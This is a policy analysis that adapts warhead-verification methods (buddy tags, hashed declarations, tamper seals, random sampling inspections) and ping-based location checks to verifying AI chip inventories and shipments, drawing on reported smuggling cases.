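Glaser (2020), in *Warhead Monitoring & Verification*, compares this later tag's response to a real passing train with its response to a simulated attempt at movement at 20 µg, twice the acceleration in Jordan's comparison. This is useful evidence about false alarms, but a real test would give engineers a tag, a truck and a few months to find a way to move the tag undetected. Jordan planned to have people attack the tag in 1991, and the 2017 team again listed a live exercise and a vulnerability analysis as future work.

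### Fakes, open gates and declarations

The most frequent criticism of the buddy tag is that the host can hide real warheads elsewhere and put fakes in their place, so that the number of tags still matches the number of apparent warheads. DeLand and colleagues reply that the hidden warheads would have no tags, so finding even one would reveal the violation, and that the host would have to guard and maintain them in secret. This reply is strong only if inspectors can visit suspicious places outside the declared sites. The team also suggests sealing the containers or measuring a random sample of warheads. These measures would work better but would bring back some of the intrusion the buddy tag was meant to avoid.

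A second problem is that buddy tags can reveal extra tags brought onto a site, but not extra warheads taken off it before the inspectors arrived. For missiles, Jordan proposed photographing the site by satellite, announcing the inspection immediately afterward and checking whether the missiles were still where the picture showed them. Alternatively, monitors at the gates could check everything that left. Warheads are harder to account for because they are small enough to hide in an ordinary vehicle, and more rooms could hold one. DeLand and colleagues say that watching the site boundary is essential, but their project did not consider how to do it.

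Other critics asked whether the tags add anything to a plain declaration of how many warheads are at each site. DeLand and colleagues answer that inspectors who check a declaration at one site learn only about that site, whereas a tag is evidence that the item belongs to the permitted total. They also say tags could work when the host refuses to declare how its warheads are distributed.

The second answer is more convincing. If the host gives inspectors a complete, up-to-date list of the warheads at all its sites before it knows where they are going, the inspectors can count the total themselves. Any extra warhead at the chosen site will then be absent from the list, just as it would lack a tag. The host's real objection is to handing over the list.

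Glaser describes a way around this called a hashed declaration. The host writes an entry for each warhead with its site, its type and the time, and adds random characters so that nobody can guess the contents. It then runs each entry through a hash function, a calculation that turns text into a code from which nobody can feasibly recover the text. The inspectors receive only the codes. When they choose a site, the host reveals the entries for that site, and the inspectors recalculate the codes to confirm that the host did not rewrite the entries after hearing their choice. In Glaser's example, the host reveals four of 16 entries and keeps the other 12 secret.

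The idea is older than the buddy tag. Fetter and Garwin imagined a neutral judge who would hold the full list and answer only questions such as whether tank 1197 was allowed in zone 11. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* goes beyond hashing by using zero-knowledge proofs, which let the host prove that its records obey the treaty's limits without revealing the records.

A hashed list needs no motion sensors, but it goes out of date whenever something moves. The host could replace every code once a day, using new random characters, so that inspectors could not tell which entries had changed. Daily updates might be a burden for a military that moves warheads by road and records the transfers on paper, and a buddy tag might be easier.

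### Tags for racks and servers

None of the tests involved a data center, so using buddy tags in one is speculative. The first decision would be whether to use one tag per server or one per rack. The table assumes eight chips per server and 72 per rack, as before. The prototype's sensor cost $8,600, and DeLand and colleagues say the custom enclosure cost about as much, so a tag costs roughly $17,000 before any savings from mass production.

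| | One tag per server | One tag per rack |
|---|---|---|
| Tags for a million chips | 125,000 | About 14,000 |
| Cost at the prototype's price | $2.1 billion | $240 million |
| Share of the accelerators' price | About 7% | Under 1% |

The last row uses the draft treaty's price for H100s. The cost of tagging servers would exceed the few percent that Fetter and Garwin thought acceptable, so tagging racks is better unless the tag becomes much cheaper. Moving a rack also takes a truck, so the exits are easier to watch.

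But an operator could take out the accelerators, leave the rack and its tag in place, and pass the count. Fake warheads pose the same problem, but this method is much easier because the cheater doesn't have to build anything. It also does more damage, because many of the proposals for chips are meant to keep them in known places, while a limit on the total number of warheads can still work with some uncertainty about where they are. Inspectors would have to check the contents of some racks, and the operator would lose part of the secrecy that made buddy tags attractive.

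In the warhead examples, the main danger is an item without a tag. But a smuggler who sold a rack would be more likely to leave its tag behind, so inspectors at a data center should worry about a spare tag at least as much as a missing one.

Some operators will not want to reveal which chips are where. A cloud company might want to hide the location of its newest hardware from competitors, and a government might want to hide the size of a military cluster. With buddy tags, the operator could move racks between sites, and inspectors would learn only how many were at the site they visited that day. A hashed list would hide the same information, and large data center operators already have databases of their equipment and its locations, so updating the codes every night would take almost no effort. For chips, then, the hashed list looks better than the buddy tag in most cases. The tag might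 still be worth using where inspectors have no confidence that the operator can keep an accurate list.

Neither is necessary if the operator declares everything. The register in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for example, would already give the location of the chips in each cluster, so buddy tags would add little to it.

### A site that cannot close for a day

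A military base can stop its traffic for a day or two, but a busy data center might find that very expensive. Food, fuel, replacement parts and staff all have to get in, and a site under construction may receive truckloads of equipment every day. The computers themselves can keep running, however. The stand-down only has to stop accelerators and tags from crossing the boundary, and there are several ways to do this without closing the gates:

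- Deliveries go to a separate holding area, where they stay until the inspectors have counted them. DeLand and colleagues suggest something similar for warheads already on the road when an inspection begins.
- Guards or cameras check departing vehicles, bags and waste for accelerators, while everything else leaves as usual.
- The operator closes one hall at a time. A reviewer of the 2017 project suggested this for individual warhead bunkers.
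- Inspectors live nearby and arrive within a few hours, which shortens the stand-down.

The draft treaty would help with the first of these by requiring countries to give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips. If a truck of accelerators arrives the day after inspectors choose a site, the inspectors can check whether the delivery was on the list before they made their choice. The draft also asks countries to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facilities as unrelated computers, which should leave fewer deliveries to sort through.

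Checking departures is harder because an operator with five surplus racks could remove all 360 accelerators and take them away in a van. Guards would therefore have to search vehicles much smaller than those needed to move a rack.

The distance between sites also matters, because data centers are often built close together. A van could carry tags between two sites 5 kilometers apart in about ten minutes, and setting out and switching on hundreds of tags would probably take longer than the drive. It would be safer to treat neighboring sites as a single site, or to leave the tags on all the time and plug them into the building's power supply. An always-on tag would need a way to erase old records, or it would reveal the operator's routine.

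Vibration might be less of a problem than expected. Cooling fans turn many times a second, so Jordan's filter should remove most of their noise. The vibration from a loaded cart being pushed past a tag is closer to the slow movement the tag is meant to detect, and only a trial in a working data center would show how often this set off an alarm.

False alarms would have to be very rare. A million chips spread evenly over 50 sites would mean about 280 racks at each. If each tag had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly showing red during an inspection, about a quarter of honest sites would have at least one red light. Inspectors could agree to ignore red lights on 1% of the tags, but this would let the operator bring in tags for almost three surplus racks, or about 200 chips, at any site it chose. Fetter and Garwin also warned that a host might deliberately cause false alarms for a while before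 cheating.

### How many sites to visit

Suppose an agreement covers 50 declared data centers, and five of them have more racks than tags. For each inspection, the inspectors choose a site at random, possibly one they have already visited, so they have a 1 in 10 chance of picking a site that is short of tags. If they always notice the shortfall, the probability that *n* inspections find at least one such site is 1 − 0.9^*n*. This is about 65% for 10 inspections and 90% for 22.

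The result depends heavily on how many sites are short:

| Sites short of tags | Chance after 10 inspections | Chance after 22 inspections | Inspections needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 36% | 114 |
| 2 | 34% | 59% | 57 |
| 5 | 65% | 90% | 22 |
| 10 | 89% | 99% | 11 |

The formula does not include the number of surplus racks. A site fails the count whether it has one surplus rack or a hundred, so an operator with a hundred is best able to avoid detection by keeping them all at one site. Inspectors can respond by visiting some sites more often, such as those that use more electricity than their declared racks should need. Every site still needs some chance of a visit, or the operator will put the surplus racks where inspectors never go.

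If the inspectors never returned to a site, they would need only 18 inspections to reach 90% in the original example. But the operator could then move its surplus racks to sites that the inspectors had already visited. Choosing a site independently each time requires a few more inspections, but the inspectors could then return to any site they had visited.

The assumption that inspectors always notice a shortfall is also optimistic, since they could miss one if the operator hid racks in another room or removed them before the count. If inspectors had an 80% chance of noticing, ten inspections would succeed 57% of the time and 22 would succeed 84% of the time. An operator that had prepared convincing empty racks for the tags left over after a sale could escape detection even more often, because the count would match.

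Most importantly, the calculation covers only declared sites. If the operator keeps its surplus at an undeclared fifty-first site, no number of inspections at the other 50 will find it. About 70 racks would be enough for one of the 5,000-chip secret sites that Scher and Thiergart worry about.

Fetter and Garwin thought tags would still help in this situation, because untagged weapons could not go to a declared site for storage, training or repairs without risking detection. The cheater would need a second, secret set of facilities, and more people would know about the cheating. This argument is weaker for chips, because a hidden data center needs power, cooling and a small staff, but no test ranges or specially guarded bunkers, and its owner can switch off accelerators that fail instead of repairing them. Inspectors would have to find the data center by other means, such as satellite images,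 electricity records or a tip from an employee.

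## Seals and handovers in shipment and storage

Accelerators for a hidden data center have to be shipped to it, usually in boxes that left a factory legally. The chips are switched off in transit, so remote location checks cannot detect them, and for weeks an inspector may be able to examine only the outside of a crate. Warhead inspectors would also face closed containers, which the laboratories planned to seal and to check at each end of a trip.

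### A sealed shipment, step by step

No agreement requires a procedure like this for chips. The version below adapts warhead practice to a crate holding one server with eight accelerators.

1. The shipper and an inspector check the contents. They read the identities of the server and its eight modules and compare them with the register. For a large order, they might do this only for a random sample of servers.
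2. They close the crate, look at every side of it, including the bottom, and photograph any existing damage.
3. They apply the seal, photograph it, and enter its number beside the crate's number and the list of contents. The shipper should not be able to edit this entry later.
4. At each handover, the person taking the crate checks the seal before signing for it. The log records the time, the place, both names and the seal's condition.
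5. When the crate arrives, a trained inspector compares the seal and the container with the photographs before anyone opens either.
6. The inspector removes the seal and keeps it for later examination, and the recipient opens the crate.
7. They read the identities again and reconcile them with the original list. The register then shows the chips at their new address.

The first step matters most, because a seal can stay intact on a crate that held fake servers from the start. The fourth gives each carrier a reason to check the seal carefully, since anyone who signs for a damaged seal without reporting it takes the blame for the damage. Each trip also needs a deadline, after which the register lists an undelivered crate as missing. The draft treaty's 14 days' notice of transfers would give inspectors time to reach the loading dock.

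Some seals will break by accident. A million chips would fill 125,000 server crates. If one seal in a thousand broke on the way, inspectors would have to open 125 crates and count the chips inside, which is manageable. If one in twenty broke, they would have to open 6,250, and staff would probably start accepting damaged crates without checking them.

### What each kind of seal proves

The simplest kind of seal is a passive loop seal. An inspector threads a wire through the crate's latch and closes the ends inside a small body that should not reopen without visible damage. The IAEA has long used a metal version, and its staff record the random scratches inside each seal before issuing it. Later, an inspector cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters to compare it with that record. If the scratches match and there is no sign of tampering, that is evidence that the latch has stayed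 shut. But a passive seal can't show when somebody opened it, and the laboratory result may come weeks after the crate has moved on.

In a fiber-optic seal, the loop is a cable that carries light. One type, Cobra, cuts some of the cable's strands at random when the inspector closes it. Light shining through the remaining strands makes a pattern of bright dots, which the inspector photographs. Comparing this photograph with a second one taken at the destination shows, on the spot, whether the seal is the same one and whether the loop is still intact.

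An electronic seal monitors its loop continuously, often by sending pulses of light around it, and records the time of every opening and closing. The inspector can compare these times with the handover log. If the seal opened at 2:10 on a Tuesday morning, and the log shows that the crate was in a forwarder's warehouse from Monday to Thursday, the inspector knows to question the forwarder. The seal depends on a battery, a clock and usually a secret key, so inspectors have to treat one with a dead battery as if someone had opened it.

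Each of these seals also needs a unique feature that is hard to copy, so that an inspector can tell the original from a replacement. For this reason, Sandia put a patch of reflective particles on the body of one seal, the Python. Tolk suggests choosing the strength of the tag by how long an adversary will have access to the item. A fairly simple tag is enough under constant, reliable supervision, but an item left in the adversary's hands for a long time needs a much better one. A cheap seal might be enough for chips on a two-day truck journey with an independent guard, while chips kept for six months in the buyer's own warehouse would need the best seal available.

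Independent assessments have found many seals weaker than their users assumed. Even a good seal is of little use if a warehouse worker only reads its number. Inspectors need to know exactly what an untouched seal looks like and have enough time to examine each one. Tolk recommends taking randomly selected seals back to a laboratory for analysis, which would simplify the check in the field.

### The walls of the container

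A seal protects only the opening it closes. The surveillance pictures that US prosecutors released in the $2.5 billion server case show large cardboard boxes, and checking a seal on the lid of such a box would reveal very little about whether someone had cut through the sides. With small containers, the walls may be a greater concern than the seal.

A tamper-indicating enclosure is a housing built so that entry leaves evidence an inspector can find. It might be a metal case with a finish that is hard to repair invisibly, or one with a thin electrical layer in its walls that an electronic seal monitors along with the latch. The inspector needs both an intact enclosure and an intact seal as evidence that nobody got in through the walls or the door.

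The enclosure must also be uniquely identifiable. Tolk prefers a container whose wall material forms a random pattern as it is made, so that nobody could transfer the pattern to another container. This is not always practical, especially if the container already exists or the other side makes it. A reusable case would be easier to control than new packaging for every trip, and it should be affordable. A case that cost $3,000 and lasted 20 trips would add $150 per trip to the cost of moving a server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

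In storage, inspectors can seal a whole room rather than each crate. A storeroom of 200 crates then needs one seal on the door instead of 200, but inspectors have to trust that nobody can get in through the floor, ceiling or walls. The seal also has to come off whenever anyone needs a crate. A room seal therefore suits spare servers that will sit for months, while a busy distribution warehouse would do better with a seal on each crate.

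### Crates that people have to open

A warhead's container can stay shut from the military base to the dismantlement plant, but crates of chips have to be opened along the way. A server maker has to take out the modules to install them, a distributor may split one order among several customers, and customs officers may want to look inside.

Each legitimate opening therefore needs a small material balance. Suppose a server maker receives 1,000 modules in sealed crates. It puts 960 into 120 servers, sends back 10 as faulty and locks 30 in a sealed cabinet, which accounts for all 1,000. If the cabinet holds only 22, eight are missing, enough for one more server. The incoming seals were intact and the contents matched, so the loss happened inside the building.

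If a distributor opens and reseals a crate without a witness, the new seal shows only that the contents have not changed since then, and the only evidence of what is inside is the distributor's word. Fewer openings would help. A crate can change owners several times without anyone opening it, as long as the register records the owner separately from the holder. If distributors had to pass crates on unopened unless they declared a reason, the only routine openings would be at the server maker and the final data center.

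### Where the documented losses happened

Prosecutors' smuggling cases are a useful test of these ideas, though most of the details are still allegations. The largest case concerns the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers, though Supermicro itself is not a defendant. A contractor whom prosecutors called a "fixer" pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and a third defendant has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

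The route in the table comes from the indictment, as summarized in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The last column is a judgment about what better checks would have found.

| Stage | What prosecutors allege | What seal and identity checks would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States to the manufacturer's site in Taiwan | An ordinary shipment | Nothing wrong |
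| Taiwan to a buyer in Southeast Asia | Delivery to the declared customer | Nothing wrong |
| Buyer to a logistics company | Repacking in unmarked boxes, then shipment to China | The loss, if only an inspector could open the crates |
| Manufacturer's audit, August 2025 | Non-working copies in the buyer's warehouse | The loss, from missing seals or a test of a few servers |
| US Commerce Department inspection, December 2025 | Some of the same copies, with serial-number stickers moved onto them | The loss, but not from reading the stickers |

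Every seal would have been intact at the first two handovers, because the declared buyer was allegedly part of the scheme. A complicit recipient can sign for the crates, break the seals and report that everything arrived, so someone outside the sale has to inspect the servers to discover the loss. That check could have been quite simple. There were allegedly thousands of dummy servers and none of them worked, so switching on five would have been enough. A warehouse may not have the power supply for this, but inspectors could take a few modules to a test bench or read a physical tag.

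Checking every crate would not have taken much work either. In a separate case, 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,900 servers. If one inspector spent 15 minutes on each crate and its seal, the job would take a little over a year of working time, not counting travel.

Who receives the results matters more. The manufacturer's compliance team became suspicious as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say two of the defendants worked to get the holds lifted, and that one arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data center space. A report of a missing seal could have been undermined in the same way if it had gone only to the company, so an outside body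 should hold the register and choose the inspectors.

Inspections also need to happen soon after delivery. The buyer ordered about $100 million of servers a month on average, but at least $510 million went to China in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. The August audit came about three months later. Authorities could limit how much is diverted by withholding a new customer's second shipment until an inspector has seen the first one installed.

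### Insiders, exporters and small shipments

In a Taiwanese case, a trading company on Supermicro's list of approved buyers ordered 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips and declared that it would install them in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. Prosecutors say 74 reached China. Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 50 of them went through Indonesia, 16 went directly and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 are still in Taiwan.

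An order of this size required company staff to visit the customer. But the nine people charged include two from Supermicro and an Nvidia manager, whom prosecutors describe as the key figure in authorizing the chips' release. Seals would have reached this buyer intact as well. An identity check at the border would have had a better chance of catching the diversion, because a register entry marked "for installation in Taiwan" would have given customs officers a reason to stop any of the 74 servers. Another advantage of a border check is that neither the buyer nor the seller chooses the customs officers.

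Inspectors still have to know what is in the box. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes an alleged scheme in which intermediaries bought Nvidia chips for supposed American customers. Workers in US warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a fake company, and the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts. To detect the swap, customs officers would have had to open a box and read the identifier in the chip or the tag on its board. The network allegedly checked the chips on receipt too, and one defendant is accused of recruiting people to inspect the relabeled chips for a logistics company in Hong Kong.

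In other cases the exporter is the suspect, so its own seal would be no evidence of an honest shipment. In October 2026, authorities arrested the owner of EarthMade, a California company, over an alleged scheme to smuggle more than $300 million of servers (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore with false documents about the final user. Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that EarthMade received over $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months.

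The US Department of Justice describes a similar pattern at another exporter, ALX Solutions. The company sent at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but it received no money from the supposed buyers and was instead paid by companies in Hong Kong and China. Bank records were more informative here than any seal would have been, so inspectors reconciling a shipment should check who paid for it as well as its contents.

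None of these prosecutions involves a thief breaking into a crate against the recipient's wishes. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald says that smuggled chips usually arrive legally in one country, where a shell company or distributor relabels them, sends them to China and disappears. Against this kind of smuggling, a seal mostly helps to establish who was responsible. If the seal is intact on arrival, the recipient cannot blame the carrier, but that helps little once the recipient no longer exists.

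Smugglers also use small orders. The 50 diverted shipments that C4ADS traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia averaged about $268,000, roughly the price of one server. A rule that requires a site visit only for orders of about eight servers or more would miss most shipments of that size. Nvidia was reportedly tightening its server checks in mid-2026 (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*). If the new checks still depend on order size, smugglers can avoid them by splitting up orders. A register that adds up every purchase by the same owner would make this harder, though not for someone with many shell companies.

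### Hidden trackers and open seals

A location tracker works even when the recipient is dishonest, because it reports where the box goes regardless of what anyone signs. Reuters' *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, published in August 2025, says that US authorities have hidden trackers in some chip shipments, and that American investigators have used this method for decades on other controlled goods, such as airplane parts. People in the supply chain described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips that had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. Reuters could not establish how often the authorities do this.

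The trackers help prosecutors build a case against particular people. They don't produce an inventory, and a tracker in the packaging stops being useful when someone throws the packaging away. Still, a small number of trackers could be enough to catch a smuggler who ships often. If authorities put trackers in 5% of shipments at random, someone who sent 21 shipments would have a 66% chance of having at least one tracked, and someone who sent 50 would have a 92% chance. Investigators choose shipments on suspicion, so their chances should be better, as long as the suspicions are good and the trackers stay hidden.

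Unlike hidden tracking, cooperative sealing requires that both sides know about the seal, that both can examine a spare, and that every crate the agreement covers has one. Sealing deters diversion partly because everyone expects the check. Evidence from a seal can also settle a dispute between governments, since the host agreed in advance to how the seal works, while a hidden tracker would look like espionage. A data center owner who found an undeclared device inside a server would also have good reason to suspect the next declared one.

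An electronic seal with a declared tracker could report the crate's position and any opening until delivery. Both sides would then watch its removal, so no tracking device would enter the data center. The seal's record would show whether the crate had gone to the wrong country or been opened on the way by someone emptying it. Signals can fail inside metal containers, so inspectors would have to allow for gaps and check the stored record on arrival. A dishonest buyer could still accept the crate at the right address, have the seal removed properly and move the servers out a week later. To catch that, inspectors would have to check for the servers at the data center the buyer had declared.

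## Checking chips installed in data centers

Inspectors visiting a data center need to find out whether any declared chips are missing and whether the building holds undeclared chips. Checking a random sample of the declared chips takes little effort and can show whether any are missing, but it cannot reveal undeclared chips, however large the sample is.

US officials already check some exported goods at their destinations. No agreement yet provides for inspections like the one below, which adapts methods from warhead dismantlement to a data center.

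### An inspection, step by step

1. The operator files a list of every chip at every site, with its identity and rack position, before it knows which site the inspectors will choose. The list can be hashed, so that inspectors only ever read the entries for that site.
2. The inspectors name a site and arrive within hours. From the moment they name it, no accelerator may enter or leave.
3. They draw identities at random from the list. To stop either side from steering the draw, each can commit to a secret number in advance, and a computer then combines the two numbers to make the selection.
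4. The operator sees the selected identities and has a fixed time, perhaps four hours, to produce those chips.
5. The inspectors check each chip's tag and ask it for a signature over a direct connection.
6. Other inspectors search the site for undeclared chips.
7. Any chip that the operator has not produced by the deadline counts as missing until someone accounts for it.

The inspectors have to draw from the list in step 3 because they would never pick a missing chip if they chose from the racks. The deadline leaves the operator little time to move a tag between modules. Short notice matters for both jobs because an operator with a week's warning could bring declared chips back from elsewhere or truck undeclared ones away.

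### How many chips to check

Suppose the list has *N* chips, *D* of them are missing, and the inspectors check *n*. The chance that the first chip they ask for is present is (*N* − *D*)/*N*. If it is, the chance for the second is (*N* − *D* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on. Multiplying all *n* fractions gives the chance that the inspectors miss the loss completely. When the sample is a small part of the site, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is close to

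1 − (1 − *D*/*N*)^*n*

At a site with 100,000 declared chips, of which 1% are gone, 300 checks miss the loss with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. They therefore have a 95% chance of finding it. If only 0.1% are gone, the inspectors need about 2,950 checks for the same chance. (The short formula gives 2,994. The exact one gives slightly fewer because inspectors never check the same chip twice.)

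| Missing from 100,000 | Checks for a 95% chance | Hours of work at two minutes per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 59 | 2 |
| 1,000 | About 300 | 10 |
| 100 | About 2,950 | 98 |
| 10 | About 25,900 | 860 |
| 1 | 95,000 | 3,200 |

The hours do not include shutting down and opening servers. It isn't practical for inspectors to look for every lost chip, so an agreement has to define the smallest loss they must be able to detect, which then determines the sample size.

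An operator with 50 sites of 100,000 chips might take only 100 chips from each to avoid detection. Inspectors who checked 60 chips at every site, or 3,000 in all, would again have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Spreading the theft out helps the operator mainly because a single missing chip is easy to explain away.

To be safe, inspectors should sample 300 different servers and not count extra modules from the same server toward that total. Opening a server takes longer than reading another module inside it, so they will be tempted to check all eight modules in 38 servers and call it a sample of 304. That has about a 96% chance of catching someone who took one module from each of 1,000 servers, but only a 32% chance of catching someone who took 125 whole servers, because the inspectors have then made only 38 separate checks.

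Honest mistakes are a bigger problem for the formula. Suppose 0.2% of the chips on every list are absent for innocent reasons, such as a repair that nobody recorded. In a sample of 2,950, inspectors would then find about six chips missing at an honest site and about nine at a site that had also lost 100 to smugglers. Chance could easily account for a difference of three, so sampling can detect small losses only if the records are very accurate. It helps to count a chip as missing only if it is not in the building, to treat a chip in the wrong rack as a clerical error, and to require operators to log each removal on the day it happens.

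### Chips that are not on the list

An undeclared chip has no entry on the list, so inspectors cannot select it when they sample from the list. To find undeclared chips, they have to choose rack positions at random, read whatever accelerators they find there and look them up in the register. By the same formula, if 1% of the positions hold undeclared chips, checking 300 random positions gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But this assumes that the inspectors have a complete list of positions, and an operator who is hiding chips will probably put them somewhere that is not on the floor plan.

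Baker's design therefore includes layout checks. Inspectors would follow power cables and cooling pipes to their ends. They would also search storerooms, cupboards and shipping containers, because following cables would not reveal undeclared chips that are stored unplugged.

A site's electricity use can help reveal undeclared chips if enough of them are running. Koopmanschap and Barten put the draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, so a site with 100,000 would draw around 100 megawatts. A hidden hall with another 10,000 would add 10%, which should stand out against the declared equipment. A hall with only 1,000 would add 1%, which ordinary changes in workload could easily hide.

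### Between visits

An inspection shows what was at the site on one day. If inspections are a year apart, the operator could remove chips the day after one and would have months to prepare an explanation before the next.

Cameras at the doors of the computer halls and at the loading docks would record what goes in and out without showing anyone's screens. Putting seals on racks that nobody needs to open would leave less video to review. The warhead laboratories' methods for testing whether a picture is live would work here, and a camera failure could automatically trigger a check of a new sample of the chips behind that door.

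Searches for accelerators at the exits would not need to be very reliable to catch someone removing chips in small batches. If each search had a 10% chance of finding them, someone who took out 125 servers one at a time would almost certainly be caught. But a single truck carrying all 125 would have a 90% chance of getting through, so guards should search large vehicles much more thoroughly than small ones.

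Cameras and exit checks also help with undeclared chips, provided they start before the chips arrive. If every accelerator that comes through the loading dock has to match a register entry, an operator would have to bring undeclared chips in by another route. Cameras and exit checks can't reveal chips that were already hidden in the building when monitoring began, so the first search of a site should be the most thorough.

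These methods all require people or equipment at each site. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no reliable way of knowing where chips go after they are first exported. Remote checks appeal to export-control officials because they could cover sites that no inspector will visit this year.

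### From signal delay to distance

Ping-based location verification estimates a chip's location from the time signals take to travel between it and trusted servers called landmarks. A landmark at a known location sends the chip a new random number to sign, as an inspector would, and times the reply. It then checks the signature and calculates how far away the chip could be.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a signal takes *t* milliseconds to reach the chip and return, the chip is at most 150 × *t* kilometers away. Light in a fiber-optic cable is about a third slower, so the real distance is usually less than 100 × *t* kilometers. A careful inspector would still use 150, because a cheater might send the signal by radio.

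For example, if a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 900 kilometers of the landmark. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China. Replies to landmarks in other cities give more circles on the map, and the chip must be where they all overlap.

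An inspector learns much less from a slow reply, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. A cheater can also delay a reply to make a chip look farther away than it is, but can't make it look closer. The test is therefore useful only for showing that a chip is within some distance of a friendly server, and it will produce few useful results in a country with no such server nearby.

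Simple forwarding does not defeat the check. If a smuggler leaves a small computer in Singapore to forward the question to a chip in China, the signal still has to travel to China and back, and the extra delay shows that the chip is not in Singapore.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared this timing-based approach with alternatives such as GPS. It found that timing was much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and still precise enough to help enforce export controls. The paper recommended combining timing checks with a central register of chips, because knowing a chip's location is of little use unless someone also knows where it is supposed to be.

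### Borders, stolen keys and silent chips

Accuracy becomes a problem near a border. A chip that replies to a landmark in Hanoi in 2 milliseconds is within 300 kilometers of it, but China is less than 150 kilometers from Hanoi, so the chip could be in either country. Each millisecond the chip takes to sign its reply adds another 150 kilometers to the possible distance. An engineer quoted by Semiconductor Engineering said that a version that measures the delays while the chip starts up could show "to a limited degree" that a chip was in North America and not northeast Asia.

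Locating chips by signal delay may be good enough for export controls, where the main question is which country a chip is in. It is much less useful for a treaty. If a government moved chips from a declared data center to a secret one 50 kilometers away, the signal's round trip would take about half a millisecond longer, and ordinary network delays could hide the change.

The check also fails if a smuggler extracts the chip's key, because the small computer in Singapore can then sign the numbers itself without any extra delay. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. This is promising, but detecting a smuggler's imitation of a particular chip is harder than telling a few chips apart when nobody is trying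 to fool the test.

A smuggler who can't extract the key can keep the chip offline so that it never responds, which means an agreement can't ignore unresponsive chips. But legitimate chips may also fail to respond because they are spares in a warehouse, are broken, or are in a data center that has no outside connection for security reasons. If every unresponsive chip were treated as stolen, inspectors would spend most of their time on spares. A reasonable rule would give each chip a deadline to respond and require the owner of any chip that misses it to present the chip for inspection.

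### Two comparisons of the methods

The most thorough comparison of the options is the September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET. They considered five types of location check: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings and topology-based methods, which estimate a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

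They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. As Feldgoise told Tavenner, only physical inspections and pings currently meet all four criteria. The others all fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

To compare the two methods that passed, the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This strongly supports pings, since the result evidently does not depend on one particular set of numbers. But more scenarios cannot correct an assumption that all of them share, and no one has yet measured how well a ping system works against smugglers who are trying to defeat it.

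CSET describes the cost of location verification as feasible but "non-trivial". Pings should scale better than inspections because most of the expense is in building the system, while inspectors have to visit each new data center. The expected benefits are leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers. Feldgoise said that these costs could deter some smuggling, but that nobody can know how much.

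The report concludes that location checks have significant shortcomings, which limit their overall value and have received too little attention. It recommends letting companies choose their own method at first, testing the results, and only then deciding whether BIS should require a particular one. A trusted third party certified by BIS would run the landmark servers, so that chip sellers would not be checking themselves.

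*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), published by IAPS, covers a broader set of measures and focuses on those that could be in place in about a year. Avellar is more willing to accept measures that a determined smuggler could evade, on the view that they can be worth having if they make evasion expensive enough.

| Location check | CSET | Avellar |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Meets all four criteria; useful for following up leads | Effective but costly; best for high-risk exports |
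| Pings | Meets all four criteria; the most cost-effective | Fairly cheap and almost immediate; little use in shipping and warehouses |
| Video inspection | Not secure enough | Cheaper than a visit but easier to stage |
| Mail-in inspection, inventory tools, GPS, topology | Not secure enough | Not among the three location checks proposed |

They differ most on video. Avellar acknowledges that an operator could fake a video feed with AI, but would still use video to investigate a suspicious result before paying for a visit. That seems reasonable for deciding which sites to visit first, but closing a case because the video looked fine would be a mistake.

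Avellar's menu also includes checks on who is really buying the chips and what the chips are for, which location checks don't show. Exporters would use specialized software to search company records for hidden owners and compare the buyer's stated use with its actual line of business. These checks might have raised doubts about Megaspeed. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that the company ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and no experience running data centers, then obtained billions of dollars in financing and bought billions of dollars of chips.

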